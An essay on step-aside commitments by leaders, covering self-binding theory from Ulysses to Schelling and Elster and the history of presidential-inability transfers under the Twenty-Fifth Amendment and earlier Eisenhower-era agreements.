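# Leaders who commit in advance to step aside under stated conditions

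## Why a promise to step aside is hard to keep

A step-aside commitment is a promise that a leader makes while in office to give up power, temporarily or permanently, if a stated condition occurs. The condition may be an illness, a kidnapping, a lost vote or a broken rule. American presidents, popes, party leaders and company directors have all made such commitments. Psychiatric patients make a private version when they sign self-binding directives, which ask doctors to treat them in a later crisis even if they refuse. The heads of AI laboratories could in principle sign something similar. All of these commitments are hard to keep for much the same reason. When the condition occurs, the leader may be too ill to notice it, or may notice it and prefer to stay.

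Writers on this problem usually start from Ulysses, the Roman name for Odysseus. In Samuel Butler's prose version of Homer's *Odyssey* (1900), the goddess Circe warns him about the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He still wants to hear it, so he tells his crew to tie him upright to the mast, and to bind him tighter if he begs them to let him go. Then he stops their ears with wax. When he hears the song, he signals to the men with a frown to free him, but they row harder and two of them add more rope. They untie him once the ship is out of earshot.

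Ulysses did three separate things: he gave an order in advance, told the crew to ignore his later orders, and had them tie him up. A few pages later, Homer describes what happens when only a promise binds the men. The ship reaches an island where the sun-god keeps his cattle, and Ulysses makes every man swear not to touch them. They swear, and promise again the next morning. Then the wind keeps them there for a month and the food runs out. Eurylochus, who had tightened Ulysses' ropes, argues that he would rather drown at once than starve slowly. The crew slaughter the best of the herd while Ulysses is asleep, and Zeus wrecks the ship and kills everyone except Ulysses.

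A leader who promises to step aside can later break that promise if he is willing to take the consequences. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that his crew would hold him there whatever he later wanted. Most of the arrangements that real leaders have signed fall somewhere between a promise and that kind of restraint, and a good deal depends on how far other people can enforce them against the leader's wishes.

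### Who is at the other end of the promise

The economist Thomas Schelling spent part of his career studying people who try to constrain their own later choices. *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (Schelling, 1980) opens with Circe's warning. His later lecture, *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), observes that people ordinarily plan to satisfy their later preferences, so someone who expects to want the late movie books a hotel room with a television. The troublesome case is the person who asks for a room without a television because he expects to want the movie, and who would even pay extra to have the set disconnected.

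Schelling pointed out that the law gives very little help to people who want to bind themselves in advance. A promise is made to someone, and that person can always release the one who made it. Someone who promises himself never to smoke again can therefore release himself whenever he wants a cigarette. A health farm cannot lawfully hold a guest who demands to leave, even if he begged the management on arrival to ignore such demands. About all it can do is agree to forgo its fee if he leaves.

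A leader's promise to step aside is hard to keep partly because leaders often control the body to which they make it. Spinoza thought that kings could still bind themselves. He wrote that they follow the example of Ulysses when they instruct their judges to disregard even the king if he commands something against established law. He also cited the kings of Persia, who were worshipped as gods but had no power to repeal a law once established, in a passage that opens the chapter on constitutions in Jon Elster's *Ulysses Unbound*.

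David Law's *The Paradox of Omnipotence* (2005) draws on a history by Douglass North and Barry Weingast to explain why seventeenth-century English and French kings found it so hard to borrow. A king could repeal any law he made, and kings did repudiate debts and seize property, including bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safekeeping. Lenders therefore charged kings more than they charged rich subjects. After the revolution of 1688, the English Crown needed Parliament's consent to tax and could no longer dismiss judges at will. It then borrowed far more, at much lower rates. A ruler can thus benefit from being unable to break a promise, which is one reason a leader might sign a step-aside commitment in good faith. But the English solution worked because someone other than the ruler now held the power to break the promise.

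Enforcing a promise takes someone who has both the power to enforce it and a reason to use that power. An investor who has lent money will pursue the borrower, but nobody will check on a man who has vowed to do twenty push-ups before breakfast. Schelling considered paying informers to report people who break their vows, but disliked the idea. His more promising suggestion was a contract from which the signer could not release the other party. For example, someone who signs up for parachute lessons could agree to be pushed out of the plane if he freezes at the door. Schelling still wanted an inspector for such contracts, because someone screaming to get out of a locked room may want a cigarette or may have a real emergency.

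He also worried that once such contracts exist, employers and judges could demand them, so signing would no longer be voluntary. A party or board that requires a resignation letter as a condition of appointment is doing something like this.

### Elster's theory, and his second thoughts

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Elster uses the Ulysses story to define self-binding as doing something now that leaves you with fewer options later than you would otherwise have had. Elster thinks people need a device to bind them, and the philosopher Bruno Verbeek traces this view to Elster's doubt that anyone can choose against their own preferences at the moment of choice. If Elster's doubt is right, a firm resolution to sail past the Sirens would have been useless, and Ulysses had to be tied to the mast.

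This seems too strong, since the crew did keep their oath for as long as the grain and wine lasted. Elster himself allowed for devices less binding than rope, and thought they were often more useful in everyday life. A smoker who tells all his friends that he is quitting can still light up, but he will face their sarcasm if he does. *Ulysses Revisited*, the first chapter of his later book, treats discarding options, delaying rewards and imposing penalties on oneself as ways of gaining by having less. For a leader, the difference between removing an option and attaching a penalty to it matters a great deal.

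Elster once saw constitutions as a society's way of binding itself, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with changing his mind by remarking, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster found this too stark, but closer to the truth than his old view. The people who write a constitution mostly restrain others, such as their successors or opponents. Even Ulysses, he noted, put wax in the rowers' ears as well as binding himself. No part of a society can claim to be its calm, far-sighted self, and nothing outside the society can enforce its commitments. *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* calls the attempt to explain constitutions as self-binding abortive, and counts Elster among those who accept that the idea explains little.

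The doubt applies only partly to a single leader. A president who signs a letter about his own future illness is planning for himself, so he is much closer to Ulysses than a constitutional convention is. But his letter does nothing until other people act on it, and they have ambitions and fears of their own. Seip's remark is also a reason for suspicion, because a leader may announce a rule about stepping aside that in practice will only ever apply to a successor.

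Another problem with relying on other people is that they may have to make hard judgments. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron used the example of a drinker who hands his car keys to a friend. The friend must decide what to do if, say, the drinker's child falls ill at midnight and everyone else at the party is drunk or has no licence. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, explains that Ulysses avoided this problem by giving his crew instructions so precise that they merely carried out his earlier will. Judges who apply an abstract principle have no such instructions, and Waldron concluded that their rulings cannot count as the community binding itself. Kis argues instead that people can hand over a decision and still govern themselves, provided that they keep adequate control over whoever receives it. He adds that an elected parliament would fail Waldron's test too. This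 may well answer Waldron's objection to judicial review, but a leader must still choose between a precise rule that may give the wrong result and a vague one that gives somebody else real power over him.

### Five questions

Any step-aside commitment has to settle the following points, whether or not its author thought about them.

1. What is the trigger, meaning the condition that sets the commitment off?
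2. Who is the certifier, the person or body that decides whether the trigger has been met?
3. Who is the holder of the document, able to produce it on the day? A letter in the leader's own desk is easy to lose.
4. Does the leader have a power of revocation, and does it survive once the trigger has been met?
5. Can the leader return to power afterwards, and who decides that?

Ulysses had good answers to nearly all of these problems. The trigger was a location, the Sirens' island. The whole crew had heard his order, so there was no document to lose. He could not revoke the order during the song, because the crew would only tie him tighter if he begged, and they freed him when it was over. The plan was weakest in how the crew would confirm that the singing had stopped. They could not hear it with wax in their ears, and Homer does not explain how they knew.

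In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) says he often asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The obvious answer is the earlier one, since he was calm and had foreseen what the later one would say. Schelling was less sure, because the wrong self might act first and bind the right one. He suspected that "both selves can be authentic", and that bystanders who choose between them are simply taking sides. Circumstances can also change. A man who has sworn off tobacco and agreed to be fined if he smokes may learn that he is dying and might as well smoke. Every answer to the fourth and fifth questions therefore has a drawback. If a leader can cancel the commitment at any time, it is hardly a commitment, but ruling out cancellation may force the leader to go for a reason that no longer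 makes sense.

### Inability and conduct

How hard the promise is to keep depends mostly on what triggers it. Some triggers concern inability, as when the leader is unconscious, held prisoner or no longer able to reason. Others concern conduct, as when the leader has abused the office, broken a rule or gone back on a deal.

A promise to step aside is easier to keep when the condition is inability. Like Ulysses preparing for the Sirens, the leader who signs can expect to be in no state to decide later, and has little reason to side with that later self in advance. An unconscious president cannot dispute the finding, but many cases are less clear. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating Capacity and Advance Decision-Making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, quote a patient who recalls being certain, when manic, that everybody else had the diagnosis wrong. But doctors can at least examine such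 a person, and it is often possible to appeal to what he wanted when he was well.

When the trigger is misconduct, that appeal is not available. The leader is lucid, has lawyers, and will say that the abuse never happened or that the rule did not cover it, and he may believe it. Waldron's objection about disagreement applies fully here, because when two clear-headed parties differ, the view written down earlier is not wiser just because it came first. The certifier has to reach a verdict against someone who is still in charge and is fighting it. "Abuse of power" will always be open to argument, so one partial remedy is to choose a different trigger that leaves little to argue about. Schelling had in mind tests like body weight or cigarette stains, and the political equivalents would be a date or a vote count.

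### A small model of refusing to go

Suppose that the trigger has been met and the leader is deciding whether to honour the promise. Let B be what he gains if he refuses to go and gets away with it. Let L be the penalty he suffers if someone enforces the promise, in which case he loses the office too, and let p be the chance that someone does. Count going quietly as zero. Refusing then pays, on average, whenever

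(1 − p)B > pL

Rearranging the terms, the promise holds only if

p ≥ B / (B + L)

The numbers below are purely illustrative, and only their proportions matter.

| Gain from staying (B) | Penalty (L) | Chance of enforcement needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 83% |
| 100 | 40 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 83% |

Doubling the penalty helps quite a lot when the prize is modest, but barely at all when it is large. With a large prize, the penalty has to grow tenfold just to restore its original effect. For someone who runs a country or a very valuable company, it is hard to think of a penalty on that scale, let alone one that anybody would impose. Eurylochus reasoned in roughly this way about the cattle. He knew that the gods might drown him, but preferred that risk to starving. Law reports the same pattern among kings, who sometimes defaulted despite the threat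 that lenders would refuse them in future, particularly when the survival of the regime was at stake.

The model leaves out the shame some leaders would feel at breaking their word, even if nobody could make them keep it. For them, the required chance of enforcement is lower. The model also explains little about a leader who is delirious and weighing nothing. Finally, it leaves out the dependence between p and B, which I think is a bigger concern in practice than in theory.

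A leader who refuses to step aside still appoints, pays and can dismiss many of the people who would have to remove him, so the promise is probably less likely to be enforced when the office is more powerful.

If the penalty is zero, the formula requires a p of 1, as in Ulysses' situation at the mast. He faced no punishment for signaling the crew to untie him, but two men with a rope could keep him there against his will. When the prize is large, a leader's commitment likewise depends less on what he stands to lose than on whether a vice president, a board or a court can remove him over his objections, and whether they would do it.

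## Temporary transfers of presidential power under Section 3

The Twenty-Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1967, lets a president step aside and later return. Under Section 3, the president declares himself unable to serve. If he cannot or will not do so, Section 4 leaves the decision to the vice president and the cabinet. Nobody has used Section 4. Presidents have used Section 3 four times, or three if Ronald Reagan's disputed transfer of 1985 does not count, each time because they were being sedated for a medical procedure.

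Before 1967, the Constitution passed a president's powers to the vice president in case of "Inability", but left open who would judge this and whether a president who recovered could regain his powers. The second question arose in 1881, after a gunman shot James Garfield, who died eleven weeks later. The Congressional Research Service reports that Garfield's cabinet unanimously wanted Vice President Chester Arthur to take over his duties, but split on whether Garfield could reclaim them if he recovered. They decided that they could not act without consulting Garfield, and that he was too weak to discuss it. Arthur did not want to look like a usurper, so he went home to New York, and the departments operated largely without presidential direction until Garfield died.

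### How the handover works

Section 3, a single sentence, lets the president hand over his powers by declaring in writing that he is "unable to discharge the powers and duties of his office". He sends the declaration to the Speaker of the House of Representatives and the president pro tempore of the Senate, the senator who presides when the vice president is away. Neither has to approve it, and Congress need not be in session. Once he sends it, the vice president runs the government as acting president. The president keeps his title and his term continues, but he has no powers until he sends the same two people "a written declaration to the contrary".

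It is not entirely clear when the first letter takes effect. The Congressional Research Service reads Section 3 as suggesting that both recipients must have it in hand. Lawyers from a Yale clinic, writing in Just Security's *How the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Applies Today* (2026), say that under Section 4 the powers move when the letter is sent rather than when it arrives, and both sections use the verb "transmit". The difference could have mattered in 2002, when George W. Bush faxed his letters on a Saturday. Doctor Zebra's *George W. Bush*, a page on a website about presidents' health, raises the question of what would have happened if the faxes had sat unread in the machine. A delay would probably have made little difference, since Bush mentions in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Temporary Transfer of the Powers and Duties* that his staff had already told both recipients about the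 planned transfer.

The Twenty-Fifth Amendment does not define "unable." According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 7* (2024), the drafters left the word open to cover emergencies they could not foresee. Courts tend to avoid questions that the Constitution assigns to another branch, so the president may well be the final judge of his own inability under Section 3. Surgery is the obvious reason to invoke Section 3. Travel abroad or intense grief after a death might also qualify, but scholars disagree about whether a president could step aside to concentrate on fighting an impeachment.

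Under Section 3, the president himself declares that he is unable to serve, and nothing in the section requires him to do so, however ill he is.

### Taking the powers back

The president is also the sole judge of when he has recovered. He does not have to consult the vice president, the cabinet or a doctor, and he resumes his powers as soon as he sends the second letter. According to legislative history quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the drafters wanted an easy return to "reduce the reluctance of the President" to use Section 3, because he might otherwise fear that he would struggle to regain his powers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 6* (2024) records that the committee that reconciled the House and Senate drafts in 1965 chose the House wording to make clear that a president could return at any time.

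A president who loses his powers under Section 4 has a much harder time getting them back. The vice president and a majority of the fifteen heads of executive departments, at least nine people in all, declare him unable to serve, and the vice president takes over immediately. The president can write to Congress that he is able to serve, but the vice president and a majority of the department heads then have four days to contest this. If they do, the vice president stays in charge while Congress decides. Congress has 21 days, plus up to 48 hours to assemble if it is not in session. The president gets his powers back unless two-thirds of those voting in each house find him unable to serve.

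The drafters trusted the president to decide when to return under Section 3 because it is for a president who is "fully aware and competent", in the words of the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment* (2024). Under Section 4, his word alone is no longer enough, because other people have already concluded that he cannot or will not judge his own condition.

But a president who was competent when he signed the letter transferring power can be confused when he signs the letter reclaiming it, for example after waking from surgery. The amendment's drafters did not think that the vice president and cabinet could use the four-day procedure to contest a return under Section 3. The vice president and cabinet would have to make a new declaration under Section 4, which nothing in the text appears to forbid. That would return power to the vice president at once, and the president's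 next attempt to reclaim it would face the four-day wait.

The vice president and department heads could use Section 4 to reverse the president's return to power, but only after it had taken effect. For a few minutes or hours, the president would hold all his powers, including the power to dismiss the department heads whose votes the vice president needed. Dismissing them might not stop the vice president from taking over again, because the House Judiciary Committee took the view in 1965 that acting heads could vote in such a case, though some senators questioned it. The president cannot dismiss the vice president, but Section 4 cannot be used without the vice president, and IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump and the 25th Amendment* (2026) points out that neither the cabinet nor Congress can make a reluctant one act.

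### Reagan's letter of July 1985

On 12 July 1985 doctors found a growth in Reagan's colon that they could remove only by surgery. He chose to have the operation the next day so that he would not have to repeat the bowel preparation. In just under three hours, the surgeons removed about two feet of his colon, and the growth turned out to be cancer.

Reagan's aides drafted two versions of a letter to Congress, one invoking Section 3 and one merely acknowledging it, and he signed the second. In the letter, which Doctor Zebra's *Ronald Reagan* reproduces, he tells both congressional leaders that he will be "briefly and temporarily incapable" of doing his job, and directs Vice President George H. W. Bush to take over "commencing with the administration of anesthesia". That is everything Section 3 requires, but he also writes, "I do not believe that the drafters of this Amendment intended its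 application" to a situation like his. He relies instead on a "long-standing arrangement" with Bush, and adds that he does not intend to set a precedent for later presidents.

Fred Fielding, the White House counsel at the time, later explained that Reagan worried about binding his successors over what he considered "a minor procedure of short duration". That is an odd description of cancer surgery under a general anaesthetic. Reagan was probably also wrong to think that the drafters meant to exclude such a brief absence. Just Security quotes Birch Bayh, the senator who steered the amendment through Congress, giving the example of a president who is unconscious for thirty minutes while missiles are on their way, which is a much shorter absence than Reagan's.

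Because of this wording, sources still disagree about whether Reagan used Section 3. The Congressional Research Service says that he implemented it "informally". PBS News' *AP Explains* (2020) omits him and calls George W. Bush the first president to transfer power temporarily under the amendment. In the Heritage Foundation's *The Presidential Succession Amendment*, John Feerick, a law professor who helped to draft the amendment, counts Reagan because Reagan followed every step and he and his wife acknowledged in their memoirs that he had used Section 3. Bayh said in 1991 that Reagan could not have transferred power any other way.

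Feerick and Bayh have the better case. A private arrangement between two politicians cannot transfer presidential power, so if Section 3 did not apply, Bush had no presidential authority that afternoon. He faced no crisis, but anyone who wanted to challenge an order from him could have quoted Reagan's own letter.

Once Reagan was out of anaesthesia, his chief of staff and his counsel met him in the hospital and asked whether he felt well enough to resume his powers. He said he did, and sent the second letter at 7:22 p.m. The amendment gives neither man a part in this decision, but they raised the question. A president who relies on his aides to draft and deliver his letters may have less control over his return than the text suggests.

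### Bush and Biden

George W. Bush invoked Section 3 by name, without Reagan's disclaimer, before a colonoscopy at Camp David in June 2002. He explained, "I did so because we're at war." He invoked it again before a colonoscopy in 2007, as did Joe Biden before his in 2021.

| President | Date | Procedure | Start and end of transfer | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan | 13 July 1985 | Colon cancer surgery | 11:28 a.m. to 7:22 p.m. | 7 h 54 min |
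| G. W. Bush | 29 June 2002 | Colonoscopy | 7:09 to 9:24 a.m. | 2 h 15 min |
| G. W. Bush | 21 July 2007 | Colonoscopy | 7:09 or 7:16 to 9:21 a.m. | 2 h 5 min to 2 h 12 min |
| Biden | 19 November 2021 | Colonoscopy | 10:10 to 11:35 a.m. | 1 h 25 min |

Accounts differ slightly on some of these figures. Doctor Zebra gives 7 hours and 50 minutes for Reagan, a figure from a history by Herbert Abrams, but the clock times on the same page add up to 7 hours and 54 minutes. The Congressional Research Service dates Bush's first transfer to 28 June, but his letters are dated the 29th. It also gives 7:09 as the start of the 2007 transfer, while other accounts give 7:16. By any of these figures, vice presidents have served as acting president for less than fourteen hours in total, more than half of it on one day in 1985.

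Vice presidents did very little while they held presidential power. Dick Cheney held his usual security meetings in 2002 and took no recorded action as acting president. In 2007 he stayed at home and wrote his grandchildren a letter as a souvenir. Kamala Harris became the first woman to hold the powers of the presidency, for 85 minutes, while doctors examined Biden and removed a polyp that might have been cancerous.

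During Bush's first transfer, the examination ended at 7:29 a.m. and he was awake two minutes later. He waited until 9:24 to take back his powers because his doctor, Richard Tubb, had recommended making sure that the sedative had no after-effects. This is only weak evidence that a leader will defer to someone else's judgment of his fitness, since Bush had no pressing reason to hurry and could have overruled Tubb at any moment.

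Most of Biden's 2021 *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives* matches Bush's letter of 2002, including the phrase "a routine medical procedure requiring sedation" and the statement that he is temporarily transferring power "in view of present circumstances". No president seems to have used Section 3 since Biden's transfer, which the German broadcaster DW listed as the latest in a 2026 report on calls to remove Donald Trump.

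### The letter Reagan did not sign

Reagan did not invoke Section 3 on the most serious occasion for using it, when a gunman shot him outside a Washington hotel on 30 March 1981, four years before his cancer surgery. He was conscious when he reached the hospital, and then went under a general anaesthetic for emergency surgery while Vice President Bush was on a plane.

Aides drafted a letter for Reagan to transfer his powers, but some of them argued against using it, according to DocsTeach, the US National Archives' teaching site, which has a copy. At the White House, Fielding explained the amendment to cabinet members and advisers, using an emergency manual he had begun to draft. At the hospital, three of Reagan's closest aides discussed using Section 4 but dropped the idea when they heard that he was stable and that doctors expected a full recovery. After Bush landed, he and a few senior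 officials confirmed the decision. Feerick, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, concluded that "a handful of officials" had settled the matter without the formal action the amendment requires.

The prospect of a full recovery was a poor reason not to transfer power, because it had no bearing on whether Reagan could respond to a crisis while he was on the operating table. Daniel Ruge, the White House physician, later said that he should have had Reagan invoke Section 3, and Bayh wrote in 1995 that Bush and the cabinet should have used Section 4.

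Sources also disagree about how well Reagan was afterwards. According to DocsTeach, he recovered quickly and indicated that he could do the job while he healed. Doctor Zebra says Abrams's history describes how the people around Reagan manoeuvred to disguise a slow recovery and prevent any talk of a transfer. If Abrams is right, the aides had a reason to keep the letter from Reagan that had little to do with his health.

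Other presidents have considered Section 3 and decided against it. Jimmy Carter thought about using it for haemorrhoid surgery in 1978, and Bill Clinton's doctor saw it as a possibility for his knee operation. Barack Obama had a "virtual" colonoscopy, which normally involves a scan and no sedation. Trump did not use Section 3 when he spent several days in hospital with COVID-19 in October 2020. Feerick says that Stephanie Grisham, Trump's press secretary in 2019, "strongly implies" in her book that he had a colonoscopy that year without telling the public or transferring power.

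### Whether practice helps

All four transfers were easy cases because the president had planned the medical procedure, expected to be back the same day and could take back his powers whenever he chose. He also gave up almost nothing, since he could not have governed while unconscious, so B in the earlier inequality was close to zero. The transfers are good evidence that the process works, because the letters arrived, the vice president took over and nobody disputed who was in charge. They provide very little evidence about what happens when a leader changes his mind, since none of these presidents had any reason to.

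The cases in which presidents did not sign may be more informative. If Grisham's hint about 2019 is accurate, the wish to avoid some publicity was enough to keep a president from signing, and he faced no consequences. When no one can enforce a transfer, even a tiny gain from refusing is enough to prevent it. In 1981 the president had far more at stake and much less time, and his aides found reasons to wait.

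Some people who study the amendment are more hopeful about the colonoscopies because they think each routine transfer makes the next one less embarrassing, so that a president with a serious illness would find it easier to sign. Two days after Biden's transfer, Feerick and his colleague John Rogan wrote a *Washington Post* article headlined "Invoking the 25th Amendment Should Be As Routine As A Colonoscopy". The commentator Adam Gustafson has argued that Bush's clear letters repaired the damage done by Reagan's ambivalent one and made it reasonable to use Section 3 for minor procedures. In a memorandum that Feerick quotes, White House lawyers called Section 3 "eminently preferable" to Section 4, partly because the public would see its use as the president's voluntary decision.

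Much of the stigma of admitting to an inability seems to have gone, at least for planned sedation. Reagan was so worried about making such an admission that he denied using Section 3 while he was using it. Bush and Biden said openly, in nearly the same words, that they were unable to serve, and the press paid little attention to Bush's transfers.

It is less clear that presidents would use Section 3 as readily for an illness with no end date. Brief transfers have taught them that their powers return as soon as they ask for them. A president who suspected that his vice president and cabinet would answer his letter reclaiming power with a declaration under Section 4 would be taking a very different risk, and those brief transfers might not reassure him much. The drafters got presidents to use Section 3 by making transfers easy to reverse, but this also means that it cannot hold a president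 to a commitment to step aside.

Routine use of Section 3 may still put some pressure on a president who would rather not transfer power. In 1978 hardly anyone would have noticed that Carter had surgery without transferring his powers, because no president had ever used Section 3. After Bush and Biden, a president who is anesthetized for a colonoscopy without sending a letter can expect reporters to ask why, unless he keeps the procedure secret.

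## Letters Eisenhower and Cheney signed in advance

President Dwight Eisenhower and Vice President Dick Cheney each committed in writing to step aside if he became unable to serve. In 1958 Eisenhower agreed that his vice president, Richard Nixon, could exercise the president's powers while Eisenhower was too ill to do so. In 2001 Cheney signed a resignation and left it with his lawyer, who was to give it to President George W. Bush if Cheney became incapacitated. Nobody ever had to act on either document.

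### Eisenhower's agreement with Nixon

Eisenhower fell seriously ill three times in just over two years. He had a heart attack in September 1955, an operation for a blocked intestine in June 1956 and a mild stroke in November 1957. Herbert Brownell, who had been his attorney general, wrote in *Presidential Disability* (1958) that it was fortunate no crisis had called for immediate presidential action during these periods.

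The law offered little guidance at the time. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on legal questions, released a Justice Department memorandum written less than a month after Eisenhower's heart attack. Its author thought that a vice president could take over only if an emergency required something that only the president could do, and the president could neither do it nor tell anyone else to. But he could not find anyone suited to certify that these conditions had been met. Courts do not rule on whether an emergency exists, Congress was badly placed to judge a president's health, and a vice president would hesitate to act in a doubtful case. He concluded that the matter was "self-determining", because when things became bad enough everybody would agree that the conditions had been met. He expected the public to recognize the president's recovery in the same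 way. Waiting for general agreement might work during a long coma, but it would be useless if a president had a stroke an hour before he had to answer an attack.

Eisenhower's agreement with Nixon left the decision to the two of them instead of relying on this general consensus. A president who knew he was unable to serve would tell the vice president, who would then act as president. If the president could not communicate, the vice president would decide for himself, after whatever consultation he thought appropriate. The vice president would only be acting president, and the president alone would decide when to take his powers back.

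In a letter to Nixon dated 5 February 1958, Eisenhower wrote that a president could be unable to serve because of disease, an accident or a breakdown in communications while the president was travelling. He thought even a few hours could matter if an urgent decision was waiting.

A major weakness of the agreement was that a president who could speak but refused to admit that he was ill would keep his powers. Joel Goldstein (2021), in *Planning for Presidential Continuity*, points out that this type of agreement let the vice president act on his own judgment only when the president could not communicate. Eisenhower's terms would not have helped in Woodrow Wilson's case. Wilson was conscious for most of the time after his stroke in 1919, and he forced out his secretary of state, who had called cabinet meetings and suggested that the vice president take over.

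The agreement may also have had little legal force. The Justice Department considered it consistent with the Constitution, but as Goldstein says of a later version, it had no constitutional or statutory status and applied only to the people who signed it. Before 1967 the department had also concluded that a vice president could decide by himself that a president was unable to serve. If that was right, Eisenhower gave Nixon no new power, but his permission would have made it much harder to call Nixon a usurper.

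Nixon's promise to give the powers back was the more important part of the bargain, because some lawyers thought that a vice president who took over kept the job for the rest of the term. They argued that powers which "devolve" on someone do not normally go back, and that vice presidents had always stayed on after a president died. The 1955 memorandum rejected this view, partly because early drafts of the clause had the substitute serve only until the president's disability ended, but it acknowledged that the question was open. If Nixon had refused to give the powers back, Eisenhower could have published the letter, but he could not have been sure that a court would enforce it.

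Nine months after the White House published the agreement, Brownell was arguing for a constitutional amendment. But he wrote, in a passage Goldstein quotes, that no procedure would be a complete answer "if one assumes hypothetical cases in which most of the parties are ...".

John F. Kennedy and his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, adopted a similar arrangement in August 1961, with a supporting opinion from Attorney General Robert Kennedy. After Kennedy's assassination there was no vice president, so in December 1963 Johnson signed a version with John McCormack, the Speaker of the House, who was next in line. McCormack would have had to resign from Congress before acting as president, even if Johnson was expected back within days. Accounts differ on whether Johnson's agreement with his own vice president, Hubert Humphrey, was written. The Heritage Foundation's *Presidential Succession* describes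 an oral agreement with nothing in writing, while Gustafson's *Presidential Inability and Subjective Meaning* (2009) refers to a letter.

### Could a president sign a Section 3 letter now for later?

Since 1967, a Section 3 declaration has had to go to Congress, so a private letter to the vice president cannot transfer power by itself. Gustafson cites a report that Presidents Bush and Clinton still secretly wrote to their vice presidents about how they wanted power transferred if they fell ill. He thinks such letters could help the vice president and cabinet decide whether to use Section 4.

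Neale (2018), in *Presidential Disability Under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment*, explains that a president expecting surgery can name the exact hour the vice president takes over, which also gives the vice president time to prepare. The harder question is whether a president can send Congress a declaration that takes effect only if something happens to him, at a time nobody can predict.

Nicholas Katzenbach, the attorney general, testified to Congress in 1965 that a president could declare his inability in advance. He suggested wording such as "if in the event I am under anesthesia or similarly unable", followed by a request that the vice president take over. The president would send this to Congress while he was well, and it would have no effect until he fell ill. The vice president would then decide whether the condition had been met and, if so, start acting as president. This would appeal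 to the president because he could reclaim his powers as soon as he recovered, without the four-day wait under Section 4. The vice president would not need the cabinet's agreement.

The wording of Section 3 is awkward for this plan because it refers to a president who "is unable" and transfers power when he "transmits" his declaration, which leaves little room for a later event to trigger the transfer. Gustafson replies that the president has very wide discretion under Section 3, and that a narrow reading would discourage presidents from planning ahead. He also doubts that anyone would seriously challenge a transfer if the public could see that the president was unable to serve.

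The Miller Center Commission, which studied presidential disability in the 1980s and was chaired by Brownell and Birch Bayh, tentatively opposed advance declarations. Its main objection was that once a president can no longer judge his own condition, only Section 4 provides a way to decide that he is unable to serve. This seems the better argument. An advance declaration would let the vice president make that decision alone, although the drafters of Section 4 required a cabinet majority to join him. The president's consent makes this less troubling, but he would have given it before anyone knew how the illness would affect him. If he were only half coherent, he and the vice president might both claim to be in charge.

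Gustafson thinks a president could also write the time of his return into the same letter. That would be risky, because if surgery went badly and he was still unconscious at that time, he would regain his powers anyway, and the vice president and cabinet would have to use Section 4.

An advance declaration also cannot bind a president who changes his mind, because he could reclaim his powers at any time, whatever conditions for his recovery it set. A president who feared dementia could carefully describe the symptoms and ask the vice president to take over when they appeared. He could then cancel the arrangement with one sentence once he had those symptoms, and might sincerely believe that he was well.

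Some scholars have considered whether a president could use Section 3 for reasons other than illness. In 2008 the law professor Akhil Amar suggested that Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama could run together and take turns as president, with Section 3 as a fallback way to switch. Gustafson's reading would allow this, since he thinks a president need not justify a declaration of inability. Feerick thought Section 3 did not let a president step aside without justification, and Goldstein agrees. Even if Gustafson is right, whoever went first could take the powers back the next day.

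In Gustafson's view, the vice president and cabinet cannot prepare their own conditional declaration under Section 4. If they could, they might threaten to remove a president unless he did what they wanted, without ever having to say publicly that he was unable to serve.

### The White House's contingency plans

Since the early 1980s, White House lawyers have kept a written plan for what to do if the president is disabled. Reagan's White House counsel's office drew it up after he was shot in 1981, when senior officials had barely known what the Twenty-Fifth Amendment said. The George H. W. Bush and Clinton administrations used versions of the plan, which the government has since released. Fordham Law School's *Twenty-Fifth Amendment Executive Materials* include the 1993 version. When Fielding returned as White House counsel under George W. Bush, he found an updated version still in use, with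 bound copies distributed to important locations.

The plans contain draft letters as well as legal advice, so in an emergency staff could fill in a form instead of working out the law. Goldstein found the plans generally useful but thought they were wrong about the amendment in several places. According to the plans, it is unclear whether the amendment covers a president who has been kidnapped or is missing, and the legislative history gives no guidance, but members of Congress discussed the capture of a president during the hearings. The 1993 plan also recommends getting the agreement of every official with cabinet rank before using Section 4, but only the heads of the executive departments have a vote, and seeking unnecessary signatures could waste hours.

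Goldstein's most serious criticism concerns the four days after a president tries to reclaim his powers under Section 4. The vice president stays in charge during that time while he and the department heads decide whether to object. The plans accept this as the more persuasive reading but describe the matter as unclear. Goldstein found no support for the other reading in the text or in the record of the debates. He traced the supposed uncertainty partly to memoranda from the Ford and Carter years, including one by a junior political aide who wrote that there were five written agreements on presidential inability but listed only four.

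The 1993 plan includes a draft letter for Clinton to use in this situation, which seems to be written as if he would get his powers back immediately. A president who was irrational but determined could sign it, claim to be back in office and start dismissing the department heads who had voted against him. He would be wrong about the law, but he could point to a document from his own lawyers' files. This is an argument for having outsiders check any step-aside document that staff prepare in private, since otherwise nobody may notice a mistake until someone needs the document.

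### Cheney's letter and the gap it filled

Cheney had survived four heart attacks before he became vice president. The Twenty-fifth Amendment has no procedure for declaring a vice president unable to serve, a gap that Feerick (2015) discusses in *Presidential inability*. The amendment's drafters knew about the gap but left it open because they feared that trying to solve every problem would prevent agreement on the most pressing ones.

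If the vice president is incapacitated, much of the rest of the amendment cannot work. The president can nominate a replacement only when the office is vacant, and a vice president in a coma still holds it. Nobody can invoke Section 4 without the vice president, and if the president needed to transfer power under Section 3, nobody fit would be there to take over. If the president died, the unconscious vice president would presumably become president.

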